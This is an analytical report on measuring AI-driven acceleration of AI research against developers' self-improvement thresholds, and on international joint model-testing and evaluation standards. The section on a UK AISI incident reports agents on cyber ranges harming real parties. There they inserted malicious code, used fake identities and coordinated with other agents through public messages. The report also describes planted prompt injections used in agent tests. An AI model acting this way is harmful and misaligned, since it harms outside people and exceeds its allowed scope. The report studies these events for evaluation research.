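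The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that scores on its capability index rose roughly two to three times as fast with reasoning models as with earlier models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem step by step before answering. Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year before reasoning models and 16 points a year afterwards. A developer whose models now gain 32 points a year is moving four times as fast as in the first period and twice as fast as in the second. Anthropic's current wording points to the faster period as the baseline, as long as AI was not yet contributing much to research. OpenAI's baseline year, 2024, includes the change in pace, and Google DeepMind's "historical rates" could refer to either period.

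"Twice as fast" also needs a definition. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of these gains in one year, which is an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the original rate.

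To speed up AI progress by a given factor, researchers' productivity would have to rise by a larger one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Under that assumption, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress without extra computing power takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company whose staff are twice as productive is therefore far from doubling its rate of progress. Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 because readers had noticed that the earlier wording could mean either doubled productivity or doubled progress.

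### When twice and five times are equivalent

Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. If one baseline-year is the progress a developer would normally make in a year, then:

extra progress = (speed − 1) × duration in years

- For Anthropic, twice the speed for one year gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 baseline-year.
- For OpenAI, five times the speed for three months gives (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 baseline-year.

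This result assumes that "several months" means three and that both companies use the same baseline. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 2 extra baseline-years. If progress in 2024 was already twice as fast as Anthropic's baseline, five times the 2024 rate is ten times Anthropic's baseline, and three months at that speed gives 2.25 extra baseline-years.

Even when both assumptions hold, a developer can meet one threshold without meeting the other. A developer that progresses at five times the baseline rate for three months and at the baseline rate for the other nine makes two years' progress in that year, so it meets both. A developer that progresses at four times the baseline rate for two years gains six extra years of baseline progress and easily meets Anthropic's threshold, but it never reaches OpenAI's.

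Anterola and colleagues propose progress at five times the trend for at least three months as a minimum standard for all three companies. They chose the less demanding threshold because a company that accepts an earlier warning should also accept a later one. However, a shared threshold at this level would miss long periods of progress at two, three or four times the trend.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's threshold comes too late, after about three years' worth of progress. At five times the normal speed, three years' worth of progress would take about seven months, so the objection depends on reading "several months" as about seven. The paper also points out that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. If a later generation were only half as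 large a step, producing it in four weeks would be only 2.5 times the 2024 speed.

The article instead proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks reaches two months, or roughly 350 hours of work. METR considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

### The Mythos Preview calculation

To make the five-times threshold measurable, Anterola and colleagues propose using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They compare a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

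rate of progress = (new score − old score) / years between the models

The ratio is this rate of progress divided by a baseline rate from a fixed period. A company crosses the threshold if the ratio is at least five and the two models are at least three months apart. If the baseline period moved forward each year, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach five.

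Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Models compared | Scores | Time between them | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 and 138 | 357 days | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview | 145 and 161 | 134 days | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 152 and 161 | 61 days | 53.9 | 3.29 |

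The first two rows each show a gain of 16 points. That gain took Anthropic 357 days in the baseline period and 134 days the second time, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. The third row doesn't count under the rule, because the models are only two months apart.

Mythos Preview is therefore well below the five-times threshold. To reach it, Anthropic would have needed to gain about 20 points in three months. The extra progress was (2.66 − 1) × 134/365, or about 0.61 baseline-years, which is also less than the full baseline-year in Anthropic's threshold, even though progress was more than twice the baseline speed. At the same pace, Anthropic would have gained a full extra baseline-year after about seven months.

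Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF of the model's system card and warn that the scores are imprecise. If each score is off by up to one point, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. None of those values comes close to five, but the lowest is barely above two.

### Two indices with one name

Anterola and colleagues recommend Epoch's index, but the scores in their example come from Anthropic's, which uses a different selection of benchmarks. Anthropic warned in the system card that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. METR calls Anthropic's version AECI, which helps distinguish it from Epoch's.

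The Mythos Preview calculation is consistent because all the scores come from Anthropic's index. Mixing in scores from Epoch's index would make it inconsistent. For example, if Opus 4.5 scored 140 on Epoch's index rather than 145, subtracting that score from Anthropic's 161 for Mythos Preview would give a gain of 21 points instead of 16. The ratio would rise from 2.66 to 3.5 without any difference in the models.

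Using only Anthropic's scores avoids this error, but it lets the company being judged choose the benchmarks. To compare several developers, a regulator would need an index that an outside organisation calculates for all of them.

The benchmarks cover only some abilities. Epoch AI found acceleration on its index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, all of which rely heavily on programming or mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate" capabilities, so a doubling on tasks that a program can easily check might overstate overall progress.

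### The year to October 2026

The best comparable evidence on later models comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

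A speed of 1.9 over a full year gives (1.9 − 1) × 1 = 0.9 extra baseline-years of progress, with a range of 0.5 to 1.8. This speed is lower than the 2.66 for Mythos Preview, but the extra progress is greater because it lasted longer. A short period that ends with an unusually strong model tends to give a high speed.

The two calculations use similar baselines. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives METR's recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. With the 16.4 that Anterola and colleagues used, the ratio would be 1.8 instead of 1.9, assuming Anthropic has not rescaled its index since April.

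Other choices affect the estimate more. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested the drop might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. All of these figures are below OpenAI's threshold of five, but some are above Anthropic's threshold of two and others are below it.

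It is also unclear whether Anthropic sped up or made a single large jump. Suppose a company normally gains 16 points a year and one year gains an extra 14 from a much larger model. It moves almost twice as fast that year, then returns to its usual speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Mythos. The unreleased models in METR's data make a single jump much less plausible, because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay thinks Anthropic both jumped and sped up, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

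### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both require AI to be a cause of the faster progress, which the index can't show. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

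Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. Part of the disagreement is about whether AI should get some of the credit for the effect of any extra computing power that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster. Anthropic's policy lists computing power among the causes other than AI.

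nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. On Epoch's index, progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had a similar change about a year later. Nobody credited the first to AI doing research, since AI agents were not yet good enough, so the second may be the same improvement in training methods arriving late. If so, Anthropic's progress could double without meeting the part of the threshold that concerns AI's role.

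The share of the speedup attributed to AI also affects the measured speed, because one of Anthropic's baselines is the progress it would expect without AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If AI accounts for only half of the extra 0.9, the factor is about 1.3. A year of progress that is almost twice as fast as in the past can therefore fall well short of a doubling when compared with the progress expected without AI.

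Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for sudden changes in other inputs, such as computing power, but also argue that a large acceleration in AI progress deserves a response whatever its cause. Faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare for a new cyber capability, whether it came from automated research or more chips. A threshold based on speed alone would also be easier to audit, though it would no longer be specific to automated research.

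### Late warnings and release dates

A speed calculated from finished models is always out of date. Anthropic built Mythos Preview without that model's help, so the gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview reflects the help of earlier models. Any acceleration that Mythos Preview caused would appear only in its successors. Anterola and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for a minimum standard, since a company that has already passed the threshold will probably be progressing even faster by the time anyone can tell.

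The measure also depends on dates that companies control. If Anthropic had published the Mythos Preview system card 45 days later, the gap from Opus 4.5 would have been 179 days instead of 134, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 2.0. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, which companies don't always publish, and they suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, and Epoch AI checked its results with a method that prevents this.

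### Met, and not met

Anthropic's threshold allows for forecasts, so it depends less on finished models but is harder to check. Over four months, the company gave several different answers about whether it had reached the threshold. The table draws on *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) for August and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) for November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
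|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Best estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Early November | Share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | The company had met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

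Zinner points out that the last two answers are compatible, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amended prospectus covers the company's future progress. The two answers estimate different quantities under the same threshold. A table that recorded only "met" or "not met" for each developer could list Anthropic as either.

The August documents show how much can depend on which side of a threshold an uncertain estimate falls. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the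 study, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because much of the evidence is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. Staff surveys are a weak substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticised its survey for its small sample and question framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

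### A speed next to a success rate

A multiple of past speed resembles an uplift ratio, but it compares two rates of progress rather than people's scores with and without a model. Anthropic treats a doubling as important in both its threshold for AI research, which uses the first comparison, and its biology protocol trials, which use the second. Unlike a success rate or an estimate of expected harm, which describes the danger at one time, a speed describes how quickly that danger may change.

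The speed of AI progress can still belong in a shared set of metrics if it appears alongside measures of what models can already do. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for a cyber capability that would normally arrive in a year, which leaves them three months to spare. If progress is twice as fast, the capability arrives in six months, three months before they are ready. The harm from each attack may be the same at either speed, but at the faster one a government should require safeguards at a lower level of capability.

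Speed of progress can be misleading on its own. Suppose the leading developer moves at the normal speed and a rival is two baseline-years behind. If the rival catches up in six months, it makes 2.5 baseline-years of progress in that time, which is five times the normal speed. It would cross the proposed threshold even if it had only copied methods that others already used. The leading developer would not cross it, although its models would be at least as capable throughout. Speed also describes a series of models, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

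Speeds of progress can be compared across domains only where each domain has a scale that lasts for years. Software and cyber both have such a scale, the time horizon, but biology has no comparable series. Based on doubling times, recent progress has been about 1.6 times as fast as the long-run rate on METR's software tasks and 1.7 times as fast on the Lyptus Research cyber tasks. The recent and long-run periods overlap, so both ratios probably understate the change.

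## Common procedures from governments and standards bodies

Two testers can compare their results only if they run the test the same way. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on this since November 2024, in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members include the US, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the UK, which coordinates the group in 2026. The members have run three joint testing exercises and published a best practice document. They agree on much about how to run and report tests but have not adopted a common metric.

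### One model, three institutes

For the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

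| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes gave the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how each program picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes had come from the test setup.

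The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the American team had spent extra time refining its instructions and the other two teams had not. The American score estimates what the model can do after some effort to draw out its ability, while the British score estimates what it does with plain instructions. Both scores are sound, but they estimate different quantities, so debugging could not close the gap.

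The institutes chose these two benchmarks to practise working together. Neither concerns weapons or hacking, and the institutes acknowledged that both were probably saturated. Tests of dangerous capabilities usually have more settings than a mathematics benchmark, so they allow more such differences.

### Agents, judges and languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safety in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes tests of two open-weight models with more than 6,000 prompts across five categories of harm. Korea AISI lists subjective grading, imperfect translations and the limits of automated judges among the lessons.

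In their third exercise, later in 2025, the members tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. One part concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed an average of 46% of its tasks across nine languages and the other passed 23%.

A pass meant different things in different scenarios. Refusing counted as a pass when the user's request was malicious and as a failure when it was harmless. If half the tasks are malicious and half harmless, an agent that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that carefully completes everything, including the malicious tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest looking at pass rates for each scenario separately.

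An agent could also pass a test because it was incompetent. In some tasks, a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent passed if it completed the user's task without following that instruction. The weaker agent did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results thinks this was because the agent was worse at following injected instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

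Two language models also judged the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one disagreed with human annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, and that both were more lenient than people in most languages. Errors of this size could hide most differences between agents. If a judge disagreed on 23% of tasks and was too lenient each time, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 69%.

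The other part of the exercise used two sets of hacking tasks, Intercode and Cybench. AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open models on both, then varied the settings one at a time. These are the average success rates before the teams changed the instructions:

| | Intercode (79 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 10.5% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 8.2% |

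The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Each model scored more than six times as high on Intercode as on Cybench, although both figures are success rates on cyber tasks. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect.

The rule for combining attempts also affects the score. Each model tried every task ten times. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 57%. A model gets full credit for these tasks if one success is enough to count a task as solved, but only partial credit if the score is an average success rate.

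Some failures had little to do with ability. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as an unavailable file, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. If the faults affected Model F more often, they may have exaggerated Model E's lead.

Even the written findings are inconsistent on one point. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of one of the two models. That model is Model E in the statistical analysis but Model F in the list of key findings.

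### What the best practice document asks for

The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. The table summarises what these evaluators should fix and what they should document under the guidance.

| Part of the test | What to fix | What to document |
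|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The reason for the test and a precise definition of the construct, before testing starts | The scope, anything left out, and why the tasks and metrics fit the definition |
| Benchmark | Suitable difficulty and enough questions | What it claims to measure, and whether it measures the construct directly |
| Scoring | The same criteria, rubric and graders for all models | The metric and the method of combining attempts |
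| Automated judge | A check against human judgements on a representative sample | Full logs of the judge's decisions |
| Prompts and settings | Constant or adapted to each model, depending on the goal | Sampling settings, reasoning effort, and each change with its reason and effect |
| Questions | Separate sets for tuning the test and for the final score | How the evaluator divided them, and why |
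| Model | A working version, checked against published results | Version, provider and known details of how the provider runs it |
| Safeguards | On or off, according to the purpose | The choice, the reason for it, and any jailbreaks used |
| Attempts | Several per question, within the budget | The number of attempts |
| Results | Checks for bugs, cheating and unintended refusals | Uncertainty, full logs, code version, and any stated awareness of being tested |

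NAAIMES doesn't require any particular metric, though it gives mean accuracy, worst-case results and pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) as examples. It also sets no standard number of attempts, computing budget or pass mark.

As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune the prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score, though it says the absolute number of questions matters more. This split prevents evaluators from reporting a score on the same questions they used for tuning, but it makes the result less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of 200 questions for the final score, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 60% extends about 14 percentage points either side, compared with about 7 for all 200.

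Two institutes could follow all this advice and still get different scores, as the American and British teams did on SQuAD2.0, because evaluators may adapt their prompts to a model when measuring its capabilities. Readers could use the documentation to see why the scores differ, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable.

The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that matter for capability thresholds. It covers automated capability tests, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but excludes uplift studies and safeguard tests, which produce attack success rates. It also excludes tests of agents, including cyber ranges and METR's long software tasks, although NAAIMES thinks many of the guidance's practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give particular attention to agents next.

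UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. But participants in the network's discussions could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. They also left open whether evaluators should use a risk model, a theory of how the property they measure could lead to harm. Without one, readers may learn little about the danger from a cyber score, even if it is well documented.

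### Other guidance, and who has to follow it

NAAIMES builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It refers evaluators to work by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, for more detail on cheating and reviewing transcripts. CAISI wrote some of this work jointly with AISI. In October 2026, AISI published its view of the technical practices that leading developers most urgently need, and described how it will work with industry to develop them.

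| Guidance | What it covers | Risk domains | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES best practice | Planning, running and documenting automated capability tests | Any | Nobody |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Any | Nobody |
| AISI's October statement | Technical practices for developing advanced AI | Not tied to one | Nobody |
| STREAM | Reporting of chemical and biological tests | Chemical and biological | Nobody |
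| EU code of practice | Quality of developers' evaluations, and measurable risk tiers | Several | Developers that sign it |

The EU code is the only one of these that creates obligations. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that a result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as the one that affected Singapore's first GSM8K score. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, and reproducibility means that others can get the same result.

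A virology test and a cyber range could both meet these requirements and still produce scores that measure different things. The code's risk tiers don't solve this problem, because each company chooses its own measures for the tiers.

Disclosure also has limits in the most dangerous domains. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions. But according to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute also thinks evaluators should withhold sensitive material, such as biological or cyber datasets. Readers might then learn which judge and how many attempts a tester used, but not how hard the questions were, so they couldn't tell whether two equal attack success rates reflect equally strong safeguards.

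### A break in AISI's cyber results

Changing a test's conditions can make new results incomparable with old ones, even when the same institute runs the test each time. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in July in which seven models made 122 attempts at two cyber ranges. AISI had given the models open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts, including nine of these 10.

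UK AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments.

Each of these changes could affect scores. Restricting internet access may prevent a model from downloading a tool it would otherwise have used, and monitoring may stop a run that would have succeeded. Better test design, however, should make success more likely. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its intended scope. AISI said it would add checks that tasks are solvable as intended.

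The changes also alter what the success rate measures. Before the pause, it estimated how often a model could complete a range with free use of the internet, as a real attacker would have. With tighter controls, it estimates how often a model can do so with restricted access. If an older model scored 60% before the redesign and a newer one scored 50% after it, the newer model might be less capable, or it might just have had fewer resources.

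The old setup also had a statistical problem, because some attempts were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A standard confidence interval assumes independent attempts, so it could make the results look more precise than they were.

When test conditions change, testers can link the old and new results by running some models under both sets of conditions. Suppose an older model completes a range in 60% of attempts under the old conditions and 45% under the new ones. A newer model, tested only under the new conditions, succeeds in 65%. That is 5 percentage points above the older model's original score, but 20 points above its score under the same conditions.

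This method is less useful for estimating what the newer model would have scored under the old conditions. Testers would have to assume that the restrictions affect both models similarly, but a more capable model might make better use of the open internet. They can't easily check this assumption, because the most capable models are the most dangerous to run with unrestricted access.

### Common hazard levels

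*AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, December 2026) calls for closer alignment between governments. Microsoft wants them to test the most advanced models before release and to set limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as autonomy, capability and risk increase. It also proposes compatible evaluation specifications, common standards of evidence and joint testing exercises. One country could then accept another's assessment if both used equivalent requirements and methods.

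If limits become stricter in stages, governments need to define the stages. They could, for example, use a common hazard scale with levels from 1 to 5 in each risk domain. If all developers used the same definition of level 3 for cyber, a government could require the same safeguards from all of them at that level. A company could no longer avoid those safeguards by setting its own, less demanding threshold. Officials in different countries could also compare their conclusions about a model without exchanging secret test questions.

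To define which models are at level 3, governments would still need to agree on the tests, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the required score. If they described the level only in words, two testers could look at the same results and assign different levels.

The same level in two domains also doesn't necessarily mean equal risk. Natural hazard scales have the same limitation. A category 3 hurricane and an EF3 tornado are both rated 3 on their respective wind-based scales, but the hurricane can affect an area hundreds of miles wide, while the tornado's path is usually less than a mile across.

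Here is an invented example for AI:

| | Level 3 for cyber | Level 3 for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model can attack a company network without help | The model can help a novice make a known pathogen |
| Extra attempts a year | 5,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 0.1% |
| Harm per success | $4 million | 100,000 deaths |
| Expected harm a year | $4 billion | 500 deaths |

If a death is valued at $20 million, the biological harm is equivalent to $10 billion, and biology is the greater risk. At $5 million per death, the biological harm is equivalent to $2.5 billion, and cyber is the greater risk. The level numbers can't show which risk is greater, because they contain no information about attempts, success rates or the value placed on a life.

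Levels also have an order but no fixed distance between them. A model at level 2 for cyber and level 4 for biology has the same average as one at level 3 for both, but the two are not equivalent.

A government could instead define levels by the response they require. For example, level 3 in any domain might mean that a developer must restrict the model to vetted users. The same level would then require the same safeguards in every domain, and officials could use the scale without claiming that the risks were equal. They would still have to decide separately for each domain when a model is dangerous enough to need a given response.

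### The risk of standardising too early

One argument against common standards is that they could lock in poor measures while the science is still changing quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes its account of current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as a snapshot, and accepts that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) notes that good standardised assessments are hard to develop because benchmarks don't capture the complexity of the real world.

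In the third joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes on the hacking tasks. A committee could reasonably have made 2.5 million the standard on this evidence, although Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might need more. That standard would have become outdated. In the later Lyptus Research study, one model's time horizon more than tripled when the limit rose well above 2.5 million, so the standard would have hidden much of that model's ability. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the exercise, was also nearly saturated by July 2026.

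Official tests also give developers a target to train for, and they may favour whatever is easiest to score. NAAIMES warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards properties that a machine can easily score and away from the ones they want to measure.

Supporters of common standards can reply that these problems apply mainly to fixed tests and metrics. A rule that testers must report their token limit stays useful when the limit changes. Waiting also has a downside, because errors go unnoticed when nobody repeats a test. The institutes found the cause of Singapore's low GSM8K score only because three of them had run the same benchmark and compared their code and transcripts.

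Standards can also allow for measures to be replaced. NAAIMES recommends giving each evaluation a version number and starting a new major version when its design changes significantly. If testers also ran several models on both the old and new versions, they could replace a poor measure and still track the trend over time.

This reply works better for reporting rules than for decisions about particular models. Good documentation can explain why two scores differ, but a government deciding whether a developer may release a model also needs a fixed protocol and a cut-off. It could adopt both for a limited period and require a review once leading models approach the maximum score. Song and colleagues see room for cooperation on such cut-offs because even competing developers may have an interest in sharing carefully defined risk thresholds.
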